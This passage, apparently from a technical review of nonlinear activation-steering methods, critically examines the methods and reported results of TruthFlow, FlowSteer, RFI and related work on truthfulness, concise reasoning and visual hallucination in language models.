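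The curve also brought the steered images, as a group, closer to images prompted directly. Butt and colleagues measured this with FID, the standard distance for such comparisons, which fell from 47.9 with the line to 28.6 with the curve. Both methods learned from the same activations, steered one concept at a time, and had their strength tuned for each of the five states. This rules out the combination of attributes as an explanation and partly rules out strength, so the comparison comes closer to isolating nonlinearity than the K-Steering experiments do. However, KANSteer also adjusts its edit to each activation's position on the curve, and the baselines did not include a straight line whose strength depends on that position.

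Butt and colleagues also fitted both methods on only the first three states and steered towards all five. The curve again did better, with a distance of 61.7 against 89.1 for the line. But outside the range of the training data, each decoder function reduces to a constant times one shared function of z. All entries of the activation then change in fixed proportion, so the curve is a straight line there and its advantage cannot come from bending. It probably did better because the direction in which it leaves the fitted range is a better guide to the later states than the overall direction of the first three.

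It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Butt and colleagues cite work on language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, so moving from Monday to Tuesday requires a different vector than moving from Thursday to Friday. Traits such as truthfulness or refusal have no obvious sequence of intermediate states, so a method that needs examples of each state would be harder to train for them.

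## TruthFlow: flow matching for truthful answers

TruthFlow trains a flow-matching network on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. Such pairs are easy to write, whereas truthfulness has no series of intermediate states to fit a curve through. For each new question, the network computes a steering vector meant to correct the language model's answer. Wang and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

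### From a question to a correction vector

TruthFlow works at one layer of the base model, layer 12 or 13 for most models. For each training question q, Wang and colleagues run the model on the question alone and record the activation of its last token, the query state h_q. They then run the model on the question followed by a correct answer and average the activations over all tokens of the answer. They do the same with an incorrect answer. The correction vector is the difference between the two averages:

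d_q = mean over the correct answer − mean over the incorrect answer.

The flow goes from query states to correction vectors, and training pairs each query state h_q with its own correction vector d_q. Under the usual flow-matching objective, the network learns to predict the velocity d_q − h_q at points z_t = (1 − t)h_q + t d_q on the line between them. For a new question, a solver starts at z = h_q and follows the learned velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 to reach the estimated correction, d̂_q.

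The flow ends at a difference between activations, which TruthFlow adds to the activations already in the residual stream. Replacing h_q with this difference would remove most of what the model held about the question at that token. The abstract speaks of moving representations "from hallucinated to truthful states", but the flow does not carry an activation into a truthful region. The points along the way have no meaning as activations either, since the point halfway along z is the average of an activation and a difference.

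This choice of start and end makes the mapping harder to learn in one respect. The velocity d_q − h_q subtracts the whole query state, so the network has to learn to cancel h_q before its output resembles a correction. A network trained to predict d_q directly could get the average correction right with a constant output.

The network is a U-Net, which squeezes its input through narrower layers and widens it again. For models whose activations have 4,096 entries, it has about 110 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many as L2S. Wang and colleagues train it on 408 question pairs in batches of 136, which makes three updates per pass through the data. For four of their six models, training lasts 25 passes, or 75 updates, and takes about two and a half seconds. The learning rate climbs over the first 100 steps. If a step means one update, training for these four ended before the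 learning rate reached its full value.

To solve the flow, Wang and colleagues use the midpoint method. An Euler step follows the velocity at the start of the step. A midpoint step uses that velocity only to look half a step ahead, computes the velocity there, and takes the full step with this second value:

z_mid = z + (s/2) v(t, z)

z ← z + s v(t + s/2, z_mid)

where s is the step size. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the exact flow carried the point 1 to 6. One midpoint step from 1 looks ahead to 2.5, finds a velocity of 4.6 there, and lands on 5.6. Two Euler steps need just as many velocity computations and land on 4.8. TruthFlow takes 16 midpoint steps, so it runs the network 32 times per question.

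The estimate d̂_q then goes through a filter. Wang and colleagues stack all the training corrections into a matrix and compute its singular vectors v_1, v_2 and so on. These are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the corrections' total squared length lies along them. The filter keeps only the part of d̂_q that lies along the first k directions:

d̃_q = Σ (d̂_q · v_i) v_i, for i = 1, …, k

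with k between 10 and 20. Wang and colleagues conjecture that truthfulness occupies few directions and that the remaining ones hold noise peculiar to each question.

They do not subtract the mean correction d̄ before computing the singular vectors. The first direction is therefore the one that maximises

average of (v · d_q)² = (v · d̄)² + variance of the corrections along v.

If the corrections share a strong common direction, the filter keeps it. A fixed steering vector consists of nothing but this common direction.

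The last step is ordinary addition. At the chosen layer, every token of the prompt and of the answer gets the same shift:

h′ = h + αd̃_q

with α between 1.5 and 4.3 depending on the model. The edit thus has the same outward form as L2S. It changes with the question, in a nonlinear way, but it does not change from token to token. The several steps of the flow all take place while TruthFlow computes the vector, and the base model's activations move only once.

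### Does each question keep its own correction?

Wang and colleagues write their training objective as an average over h_q and d_q drawn from p_q ⊗ p_d, which usually denotes two independent draws. This is probably just loose notation, since they call it the joint distribution and their algorithm draws matched pairs. If the draws were independent, a query state would hold no information about its correction. A one-step flow would then give every question the mean correction, and an exact flow would give each question a plausible correction unrelated to that question.

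Matched pairs remove this problem but leave a second one. A flow can reproduce the overall distribution of corrections without giving each query its own correction. Suppose activations had only one entry. Type A questions have query states near −1 and need corrections near +2. Type B questions have query states near +1 and need corrections near −2.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Query state (t = 0) | −1 | +1 |
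| Correct correction (t = 1) | +2 | −2 |
| Velocity along the line | +3 | −3 |
| Position on the line at t = 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| End point of the exact flow | −2 | +2 |

Where the lines meet, the network learns the average of +3 and −3, which is 0. After that, positions to the left of 0 lie on type B lines, whose velocity is −3. A point that starts at −1 slows down as it approaches 0, then turns back towards −2. Half the end points lie near −2 and half near +2, as in the training data, but every question has received the other type's correction.

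The same thing happens with any pairing in one dimension, because the paths of a flow never meet and so the lowest start always goes to the lowest end. A cruder solution with a single full Euler step would do better here. The starting velocity at −1 is +3, so the step lands on +2, the right correction.

Activations have thousands of entries, and there the lines rarely meet. The lines of questions A and B pass through the same point at time t only if

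(1 − t)(h_A − h_B) + t(d_A − d_B) = 0.

Two lines meet at the same t only if the difference between their query states points in exactly the opposite direction to the difference between their corrections. In one dimension there are only two directions, so random pairs of lines cross about half the time. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles. If the two differences are at right angles and equally long, the lines stay at least 71% of that length apart. The 408 training questions give about 83,000 pairs of lines, and probably none of them cross. The corrections may vary mostly in a few directions, as Wang and colleagues suppose, but differences between the query states keep the lines apart until t is close to 1.

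In such a space, a large enough network can learn to send every training question to its own correction. Its output for a new question, whose query state lies on none of the training lines, depends on how it interpolates between them. Experiments on image data in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) are consistent with this. Studies in few dimensions had credited noise in the training target with making flow models generalise, but that noise did not explain generalisation in realistic high-dimensional data. The models generalised where a network of limited capacity failed to fit the exact velocity field. For TruthFlow, this would mean that success on new questions depends on how smoothly the network interpolates between 408 examples, as it would for a plain regression from h_q to d_q.

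### Results on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, each with one best answer, several other correct answers and some incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues train on 408 questions, using the best answer and the first incorrect answer of each, and test on the other 409. GPT-4 judges whether each generated answer is closer to the correct or the incorrect reference answers (the True score) and, with a separate prompt, whether it is informative (the Info score). The main measure, True*Info, is the product of the two rates, so it penalises a model that gets its True score by declining to answer.

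The fixed-vector comparison is ITI (inference-time intervention), which Li and colleagues published in 2023. ITI does not edit a whole layer. It looks at attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer that move information between tokens, and fits a linear classifier to each head to see how well its output separates true from false answers. It picks the heads with the best classifiers and adds to each one's output a fixed vector:

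a′ = a + ασv

where a is the head's output, v the difference-of-means direction for that head, and σ the standard deviation of the head's outputs. The other baselines are NL-ITI, which replaces the linear classifiers with small MLPs; TruthX, which edits activations in a learned "truthful" space and exists only for Llama-2-7B; and two methods that adjust the model's output probabilities, DoLa and Activation Decoding.

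| Model | No steering | ITI | Best baseline | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.56 | 43.11 | 49.49 (TruthX) | 54.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.79 | 47.43 | 52.97 (NL-ITI) | 54.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.97 | 49.32 | 50.89 (DoLa) | 61.15 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 74.39 | 71.07 | 75.53 (Activation Decoding) | 76.75 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 69.99 | 64.34 | 73.57 (Activation Decoding) | 74.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.33 | 61.46 | 61.46 (ITI) | 73.35 |

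All six models are chat or instruction-tuned versions, and the numbers are True*Info in percent. TruthFlow scores highest in every row, but its gain over the unsteered model ranges from 1.3 to 15.0 points. Wang and colleagues report one split of the questions and no error bars. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, calculated that even a test on all 817 questions would detect a difference four times out of five only if it were at least 4.8 points. With half as many questions, the threshold rises to about 7 points. The gains on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 are well above that. Those on Llama-2-13B and Mistral v0.2 could easily be noise, and the gain on Mistral v0.3 is borderline.

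The multiple-choice results, which don't involve an AI judge, support this division only in part. The share of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability rose from 32.76% to 41.08% on Llama-3 and from 35.21% to 44.01% on Gemma-2. On each Mistral model, one of the two multiple-choice measures rose and the other fell. The order is reversed for the two Llama-2 models, where the share rose by 6.1 points on the 13B model, whose True*Info gain looked like noise, and by only 2.4 points on the 7B model.

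Part of the gain may also come from the choice of settings. Wang and colleagues use a different layer, α, k and number of training passes for different models, and they describe no separate validation questions for choosing them. In their comparison of five layers on Llama-3, layer 12 scores 61.15, the same as in the main results, so they appear to have run the comparison on the test questions. The next best layer scores 54.36, and two of the five score about 44, below the unsteered model. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes any method look better than it is. At 54.36, TruthFlow would still beat DoLa, the best baseline on this model, but by 3.5 points instead of 10.

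The paper's example answers show the effect of steering. When asked which subjects Einstein flunked in school, unsteered Llama-3 names French and geography, while the steered model says he failed none. When asked which U.S. state grows the most peaches, the unsteered model says Georgia and the steered model says California. When asked what happens if you rub an old lamp, the steered model says that nothing usually happens, which the judge marks as true but uninformative.

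### How much of the gain comes from the flow

To separate the flow from the projection, Wang and colleagues run TruthFlow without projecting onto the singular vectors:

| Model | Version | α | True | Info | True*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No steering | – | 52.32 | 91.69 | 47.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Flow only | 1.0 | 53.55 | 89.98 | 48.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Flow and projection | 4.3 | 64.79 | 94.38 | 61.15 |
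| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | – | 64.30 | 90.71 | 58.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Flow only | 1.5 | 70.17 | 92.18 | 64.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Flow and projection | 1.5 | 76.53 | 95.84 | 73.35 |

On Llama-3, the unprojected flow adds 0.2 points, making five more of the 409 answers true and seven fewer informative. Wang and colleagues conclude from this table that the unprojected flow significantly improves truthfulness, but only the Gemma-2 rows support this.

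Wang and colleagues also use different strengths for the two Llama-3 versions. They set α = 1.0 without the projection, because the flow's output should then already be a correction of the right size, and raise it to 4.3 with the projection to make up for the shorter vector. If 4.3 roughly restores the original length, the projection kept less than a quarter of the vector's length and about a twentieth of its squared length. Most of what the flow produced for Llama-3 would then lie outside the ten main directions of the real corrections. Either real corrections spread over many more than ten directions, or the flow had not learned to produce them. The second explanation is plausible because the network had 75 updates and first had to learn to cancel the query state h_q. Any h_q left over would stay in the edit until the projection removed it.

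On Gemma-2, Wang and colleagues found that the vectors before and after projection were close in length, and they kept α the same. For a projection like this one, the ratio of the two lengths equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so vectors of nearly equal length also point in nearly the same direction. The two Gemma-2 versions should therefore apply almost the same edit, yet they score 8.7 points apart. Either the small part that the projection removed was lowering the score a lot, or small changes to the edit can move this score by several points. If the second is true, a gap of that size between methods is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems.

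None of this shows whether the flow does better than a much simpler method. One control would take the mean correction d̄, project it the same way, tune α, and add it for every question. If it scored close to 61 on Llama-3, the gain would come from a shared direction and a good choice of layer and strength. A second control would fit a plain regression from h_q to d_q, with the same projection, to test whether 32 runs of a flow network improve on a single prediction. The February 2025 preprint includes neither control, even in its appendices. ITI can't replace the first control because it edits selected attention heads across several layers, with its own strengths. Where it scores lower than TruthFlow, the cause could be the location of the edit as easily as the fixed vector.

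Input-dependent vectors seem to help with truthfulness, but computing them does not require a trained network. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the activations of each selected head into two to six clusters for true answers and as many for false ones. It matches false clusters to true clusters so that the resulting directions are as parallel as possible. For each new input, the method picks either the direction best aligned with the current activation or the direction of the nearest cluster. On TruthfulQA, with six models, this raised the product of the truth and information rates by 9.9% on average over the best input-independent method. A lookup among a few fixed vectors would be another sensible control for TruthFlow, because it would show how closely the correction has to depend on the question.

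### Transfer to other question sets

Wang and colleagues also claim that TruthFlow transfers to unseen benchmarks. They train it on all of TruthfulQA, apply it to Llama-3, and test it on HaluEval, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. HaluEval has 10,000 questions, each with a correct answer and an invented one. The Natural Questions and TriviaQA sets, prepared by Li and colleagues, have 3,610 questions each.

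| Benchmark | Score | No steering | TruthFlow | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | True | 36.74 | 36.82 | 25.76 |
| HaluEval | True*Info | 33.86 | 33.87 | 16.13 |
| Natural Questions | True | 57.78 | 58.01 | 49.22 |
| Natural Questions | True*Info | 50.36 | 51.21 | 38.07 |
| TriviaQA | True | 64.02 | 64.90 | 58.56 |
| TriviaQA | True*Info | 55.43 | 56.49 | 46.85 |

Wang and colleagues write that TruthFlow "significantly enhances" both scores. On the full sets, the gain in True is 8 more true answers out of 10,000 on HaluEval, 8 out of 3,610 on Natural Questions, and 32 out of 3,610 on TriviaQA. The first two gains are negligible, and the third is about as large as the score's sampling error of 0.8 points. The table supports a weaker claim, that TruthFlow did no harm on other kinds of question.

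ITI hurt performance on all three sets. Judging by its scores on HaluEval, only 63% of its answers were informative, against 92% for the unsteered model, so the fixed vector seems to have made the model evasive. But the comparison also depends on steering strength. Wang and colleagues set TruthFlow's α separately for each benchmark, at 0.5 for HaluEval and TriviaQA and 1.5 for Natural Questions, compared with 4.3 in the main Llama-3 experiment. They list no such adjustment for ITI. Any steering method's scores approach those of the unsteered model as its strength approaches zero, so TruthFlow should stay close to them at one-ninth of its usual strength. ITI might have stayed close too at a similarly reduced strength.

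The gain may fail to transfer because TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and the right reply is often to deny the premise. Many of the steered answers that Wang and colleagues print begin with "There is no" or "There are no": no specific effects of red shoes, no known scientific effect of seeing the full moon. Steering the model towards denying premises would help on such questions but do little for a trivia question with a plain factual answer. If so, the correction vectors encode a style of answering more than a general tendency to be truthful. Training the vectors on ordinary trivia and testing them on TruthfulQA would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

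### Comparisons in later work

Later papers on steering for truthfulness offer little independent evidence about TruthFlow. *REAL* (2025) reports its multiple-choice results for two Llama-2 models, but all four scores match the published ones to the second decimal, so they are almost certainly copies. IDEEA's comparisons leave TruthFlow out. *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also omits it, although three of the paper's baselines adapt to the input. The paper's method, QRAE, starts from the fixed mean vector and trains a network to adjust it for each question, with a reward that measures how much the adjusted vector improves on the fixed one. TruthFlow's experiments lack this comparison between adapted and fixed vectors.

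Scores from different papers cannot fill the gap, because the unsteered scores differ too much. Unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 47.97 on True*Info in Wang and colleagues' tests and 62.0 in Liao and colleagues', which is higher than TruthFlow's steered 61.15. Prompts and judges also vary from paper to paper. *UniSteer* (2026), a later flow-matching system, uses all 817 questions and a fine-tuned Llama-2 judge. The judge alone can determine the outcome. Sun used three combinations of judge and prompt to score the answers of a learned adapter, a small trained module that adjusts the model's output probabilities. The adapter scored 1 point better, 3 points worse and 21 points worse than the unsteered model.

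Measurements of ITI are unstable in the same way. On Llama-3-8B it gained 1.4 points in Wang and colleagues' test and 7.0 in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), while Sun found it 3 points below the unsteered model on 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues saw its True score fall slightly, while *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a small rise, from 56.40 to 57.64, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. GPT-5.1 rated the unsteered model 26% informative, whereas GPT-4 had rated it 90%. Because ITI's results vary this much, a lead over it is weaker evidence than a lead over a well-tuned fixed vector at the same layer would be.

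Wang and colleagues also did not test any prompting method, though prompts that ask for some reasoning do well on this benchmark. In Sun's tests, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think step by step raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 61.1% to 73.0%. That gain of about 12 points is close to TruthFlow's 13 on the same model, though the protocols differed. The step-by-step prompt also helped on the two other question sets Sun tried, by 5.6 and 19.4 points. A version limited to one or two sentences scored 75.0%, so longer answers do not explain the result. Wang and colleagues' prompt asks the model to answer concisely and does not ask it to think first.

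## Flow matching for shorter reasoning and for fewer visual hallucinations

Two systems published in 2026 apply flow matching to goals other than truthfulness. FlowSteer shortens the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. RFI (rectified flow intervention) makes models that take images as input less likely to describe objects that are not in the image. Both systems train a separate flow for each base model.

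Like TruthFlow, RFI uses the flow to generate a vector, which it adds to the activations. FlowSteer runs the flow on the activation itself and replaces the activation with the flow's end point. This is riskier because the new activation must contain everything the model still needs at that token, including its progress on the problem, whereas adding a vector keeps the old activation in the sum. FlowSteer also has to run its solver at every edited token, while RFI runs it once per question.

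| | FlowSteer | RFI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the flow | activation at the end of a "reflecting" step | activation of the last token of the question |
| End of the flow | activation at the end of an "executing" step | difference between activations after a correct and a false caption |
| Pairing | closest match within a batch of 32 | by image |
| Layer edited | 20 (1.5B and 7B models), 55 (32B model) | about 15 |
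| Tokens edited | every blank line between steps | every token of the answer |
| Velocity network | MLP, 47 to 210 million parameters | not reported |
| Solver | Dopri5, adaptive number of steps | not reported |

### How FlowSteer works

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, asked for a coefficient in a cubic equation, soon reached the right value, −256, but went on recalculating it until it hit a limit of 10,000 tokens. With FlowSteer, it gave the same value after 1,367 tokens.

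*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner et al., 2026) builds on *SEAL* (2025), which steers with a fixed vector. SEAL splits a chain of reasoning into steps at the blank lines and sorts the steps by keyword. A step with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" counts as reflection or as a transition to another approach, and any other step counts as execution. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of the execution steps and those of the other steps.

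FlowSteer uses SEAL's labels, layers and tokens, but replaces its vector with a flow from the reflection and transition activations to the execution activations. Li and colleagues collect both sets of activations from each model's solutions to between 1,000 and 3,600 training problems from the MATH dataset, half of them solved correctly. This gives 55,000 to 79,000 pairs per model.

No reflection step has a natural partner among the execution steps. Li and colleagues therefore draw 32 activations of each kind and choose the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, a technique called minibatch optimal transport. For the 1.5B model, each of the 1,000 problems supplies about 55 pairs. If batches are random, only about 3% of the starting points have even one candidate partner from the same problem. The flow thus learns almost entirely from lines that join activations from different problems,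 and only the preference for short moves preserves the details of the current problem.

Training failed at first because a few entries of each activation are far larger than the rest. With squared error, or with the usual rescaling by mean and standard deviation, the flow diverged and the steered model correctly answered at most 1.7% of the questions in any benchmark. FlowSteer uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It also rescales each entry by its median m and interquartile range q, separately for the source S and the target T.

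This rescaling may do some of the steering. If FlowSteer converts the end point back with the target's statistics, as separate rescaling implies, then even a network that outputs zero velocity would produce the edit

x′ = m_T + (q_T / q_S)(x − m_S)

for each entry x. This linear map shifts and stretches every entry to fit the target set, which is already more than a fixed vector can do.

### A push from a formula

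The flow also tended to stall. The source and target sets overlap, and the pairing favours close partners, so in some regions the learned velocity is near zero. Li and colleagues add a push they call probabilistic guidance. They approximate each set by a normal distribution with independent entries, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ for the source and μ₁ and σ₁ for the target, and compute for each entry

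g(x) = (μ₁ − x)/σ₁² − (μ₀ − x)/σ₀².

Like ODESteer's velocity, this is the gradient of a log-density ratio, but it needs no training beyond estimating the averages and spreads. It is linear in x.

With ĝ for g scaled to length 1 and η for the strength of the push, the activation follows

dx/dt = v(x, t) + ηg(x) − (v(x, t)·ĝ)ĝ.

Li and colleagues describe the last term as weakening the guidance wherever the learned velocity v is large. The algebra does not bear this out. The speed in the direction of ĝ is

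v·ĝ + η‖g‖ − v·ĝ = η‖g‖,

so the learned velocity cancels. The formula alone decides how fast the activation moves in the guidance direction, and the network controls only movement at right angles to it.

The network is a plain MLP that takes the activation and the time as input. It has six layers for the 1.5B and 7B models and eight for the 32B model, and adds 0.6% to 3.1% to the base model's parameter count. Training takes 1.7 to 3 million updates and less than 24 hours on one GPU, even for the largest model. The solver, Dopri5, adjusts its step size to keep the estimated error under a tolerance of 0.001, so the number of steps varies. Li and colleagues do not report how many it takes.

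### Accuracy and tokens saved

The tests use QwQ-32B and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of the five benchmarks, MATH500, GSM8K (school problems), and the competitions AIME24 and AMC23 test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The baselines include SEAL; Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for terse drafts; and AlphaOne, which intervenes on the tokens the model writes. Each cell below gives accuracy and tokens per answer, averaged over the five benchmarks.

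| Method | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.2%, 6,936 | 68.5%, 5,327 | 81.4%, 5,446 |
| Chain of Draft | 48.1%, 6,625 | 68.3%, 4,942 | 84.2%, 4,943 |
| AlphaOne | 52.8%, 4,329 | 71.2%, 4,523 | 80.1%, 4,079 |
| SEAL | 56.5%, 5,341 | 73.1%, 4,605 | 82.4%, 5,072 |
| FlowSteer without guidance | 52.3%, 5,615 | 71.5%, 4,444 | 83.5%, 4,927 |
| FlowSteer | 58.0%, 5,083 | 74.5%, 4,181 | 87.1%, 4,922 |

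Compared with no steering, FlowSteer uses 27%, 22% and 10% fewer tokens on the three models and raises accuracy on all of them. SEAL, which steers with a fixed vector, achieves most of this saving, and FlowSteer uses only 3% to 9% fewer tokens than SEAL. Li and colleagues also compared FlowSteer's token counts with those of the most accurate rival, usually SEAL, in the 12 settings where accuracy differed by less than five points. FlowSteer used fewer tokens in 10 of them (one-sided p = 0.032).

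FlowSteer's accuracy lead over SEAL comes almost entirely from two competitions, AIME24 (30 questions) and AMC23 (40 questions). Each counts as much in the average as MATH500, which has 500 questions. Across all three models, FlowSteer answered about 12 more of the 210 competition questions correctly than SEAL in a single run, eight of them with QwQ-32B. On MATH500, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, FlowSteer scored between 1.8 points below and 1.4 points above SEAL.

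The largest lead that Li and colleagues advertise for FlowSteer over SEAL is 6.0 points on AMC23 with the 1.5B model, with 14.5% fewer tokens. SEAL's reported score of 66.5% can't be right, because AMC23 has 40 questions and every possible score is a multiple of 2.5%. The nearest possible score is 67.5%, which would make the lead two questions. Li and colleagues also chose the strengths of both methods separately for each benchmark, using a quarter of its questions. The reported scores seem to include that quarter, since FlowSteer's 72.5% on AMC23 is 29 of 40 and is impossible on the remaining 30 questions.

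Part of the reduction in tokens comes from answers that would otherwise have run to the token limit. Among correct answers, the 1.5B model used about as many tokens with FlowSteer as without it (2,285 against 2,263), although the steered model also solved harder problems. The 7B model's correct answers got shorter, from 3,221 tokens to 2,563.

The solver's running time offsets part of the time saved by shorter answers. On QwQ-32B, an answer took 190 seconds on average with FlowSteer, 197 without steering and 185 with SEAL. On the 7B model, FlowSteer was the fastest method tested, averaging 113 seconds compared with 141 without steering.

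### What the flow adds to a linear edit

Li and colleagues ran no single-step version of the flow, and they do not report results for guidance without the network or for the rescaling alone. SEAL is their only steering-vector control. They describe LinearAcT, an earlier method that moves one set of activations onto another with a linear map, but do not test it. In the table, the flow without guidance had lower average accuracy than SEAL on the two smaller models. On the 1.5B model, most of that gap is a difference of six AIME24 questions, so it may be noise, but FlowSteer's lead may be noise too.

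Li and colleagues' main evidence for the flow is the distance between steered and target activations. On one measure, FID, the distance for the 1.5B model fell from 8,227 without steering to 4,640 with SEAL and 690 with FlowSteer. But FID compares only means and covariances, and a linear map can in principle match both. The result shows that shifting the mean is not enough to align the two sets, but it doesn't show that the map has to be nonlinear. The activations also came from the MATH training problems on which they had trained the flow.

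Better labels may matter more than a richer map. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) restarted the same 1.5B model ten times from just before each of 541 steps that SEAL's keywords had flagged. The behaviour recurred in about one in six restarts on average, and they class 93.3% of the steps as unstable. They then built a fixed vector only from steps where the behaviour recurred in at least eight of the ten restarts, and removed four directions that carry the content of the question.

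On MATH500, this fixed vector scored 78.4%, against 73.4% for SEAL and 60.8% for the unsteered model. FlowSteer beat SEAL by 1.4 points on the same model and benchmark. The protocols differ, since Zhuang and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which favors short answers more than Li and colleagues' limit of 10,000. Even so, most of FlowSteer's starting points probably come from unstable steps too, and a more expressive map fitted to wrong labels will reproduce their errors.

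Li and colleagues trained the flow only on mathematics, but it also raised accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench by three to five points on every model, while using 7% to 13% fewer tokens. SEAL's vector, extracted from the same data, transferred nearly as well, scoring within 1.2 points of FlowSteer on each model. Li and colleagues did not test a flow on any model other than the one it was trained for. Zhuang and colleagues did reuse their fixed vector on other models, and it raised the scores of two related 1.5B models by 15.4 and 8.6 points without new extraction.

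### RFI: a correction vector for image questions

*RFI* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) steers two vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. Its training data are 100 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, each paired with one correct caption and one that mentions things not in the photograph.

As in TruthFlow, the flow starts from the activation of the question's last token. Cheng and colleagues get the end point by running the model twice more, once on the image with the correct caption and once on a degraded image with the false caption. They then subtract the second activation from the first. The degraded image is an average of several copies, each with a small black rectangle in a random place. The correction combines two contrasts, true against false text and clear against degraded image, and no experiment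 separates them.

At run time, RFI projects the flow's output and adds it throughout the answer, as TruthFlow does. Cheng and colleagues say they follow TruthFlow's training method, with 25 passes through the data for LLaVA and 40 for Qwen-VL. If they also kept TruthFlow's batch size of 136, each pass over 100 examples would produce only one update.

They justify the flow with a flawed proof that no fixed vector can reduce hallucination on every input. The proof starts from two inputs whose loss gradients have a negative dot product, and concludes that any vector that helps one must hurt the other. But gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) have a dot product of −0.5, and a shift of (−1, −2) lowers both losses, by 1 and 1.5 to first order. Two gradients rule out a vector that helps both only if they point in exactly opposite directions. With 100 examples and thousands of dimensions, some fixed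 vector will usually lower the loss on all the examples. Only an experiment can show whether it would also work on new images.

### RFI's results

The main test is POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects in images that L2S also used. Cheng and colleagues run nine subsets, which combine images from three datasets with three ways of choosing absent objects to ask about, and the table shows the average accuracy. VCD and DeCo adjust the model's predictions during generation, while VTI and ICT apply fixed corrections.

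| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| DeCo | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| VTI | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| VCD | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| ICT | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| RFI | 86.7% | 87.5% |

RFI leads on average, but not in every subset, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues claim. On Qwen-VL with COCO images, ICT has higher accuracy on one subset and higher F1 on another. On LLaVA, RFI leads ICT by less than one point. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the benchmark's COCO images and found enough wrong labels to change the ranking of models noticeably, so leads of this size on COCO are not reliable.

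The comparison with the unsteered model is also uncertain. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that models score much higher on POPE when they always pick the most likely word than when they sample at random, and traced some published gains to that change. Cheng and colleagues do not report which setting they used for either the unsteered model or RFI.

POPE's two kinds of error can be worked out from the reported accuracy and F1, because exactly half of the questions concern objects that are present. Averaged over the nine subsets, they are:

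| Error | LLaVA, no steering | LLaVA, RFI | Qwen-VL, no steering | Qwen-VL, RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to an absent object | 17.1% | 14.4% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| "No" to a present object | 23.2% | 12.3% | 25.4% | 15.2% |

At least four-fifths of RFI's gain comes from recognising objects that are in the picture. Only the first row measures hallucination, and it improves by two or three points. On two of the three COCO subsets, steered Qwen-VL said "yes" to absent objects more often than before. The vector does more than make the model say "yes" more often, since that alone would have increased false "yes" answers overall. It improves perception, but has only a small effect on invented objects, which RFI is meant to reduce.

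The second benchmark, MME, covers the existence, number, position and colour of objects, and includes some commonsense questions. Each category is worth 200 points. RFI beat ICT by 27.9 points on LLaVA and 47.5 on Qwen-VL, but did slightly worse at counting.

These results are better evidence of transfer than TruthFlow's. Cheng and colleagues trained on captions and tested on yes-or-no questions, and the gains on the two other image datasets were about as large as on COCO, or larger. They trained a separate flow for each model and did not test either flow on the other model.

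No experiment compares RFI with a linear or single-step version, or with the projected mean vector, which TruthFlow's tests also lacked. VTI is not a substitute for the projected mean vector because it adds its fixed vectors at all layers, as *Revis* (2026) describes. Cheng and colleagues plot the shifts for 20 images and note that some run against the average direction. The plot shows that the flow's output varies with the input, but a poorly trained network's output would also vary.

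RFI adds about a quarter of a second per question on LLaVA, which is 9% more time for a 100-token answer but nearly doubles the time for a five-token one. Cheng and colleagues train on captions but test on two benchmarks of short questions with short answers, so they do not measure whether steered captions become shorter, vaguer or less fluent.

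## HyperSteer: a network that turns a written instruction into a steering vector

TruthFlow, FlowSteer and RFI each learn a single goal, so a new goal requires collecting new activations and training a new network. HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2025, instead takes a steering instruction in plain English, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and returns a steering vector. After one training run it can produce a vector for any instruction, but the vector's quality depends heavily on whether the instruction appeared in training.

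### From an instruction to a vector

In HyperSteer, Sun and colleagues start the hypernetwork H as a trainable copy of the base model and put a small MLP on top. The copy processes the instruction s, and the MLP converts the last token's activation at the last layer into a vector Δ, the same size as the base model's activations. The frozen base model then answers the user's prompt x with Δ added to every token's activation at layer 20.

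Sun and colleagues built three variants, which differ in what H reads besides the instruction:

- The instruction-only variant ("no context") reads nothing else, so its edit is a constant shift.
- The in-context variant reads the instruction and the user's prompt as one text.
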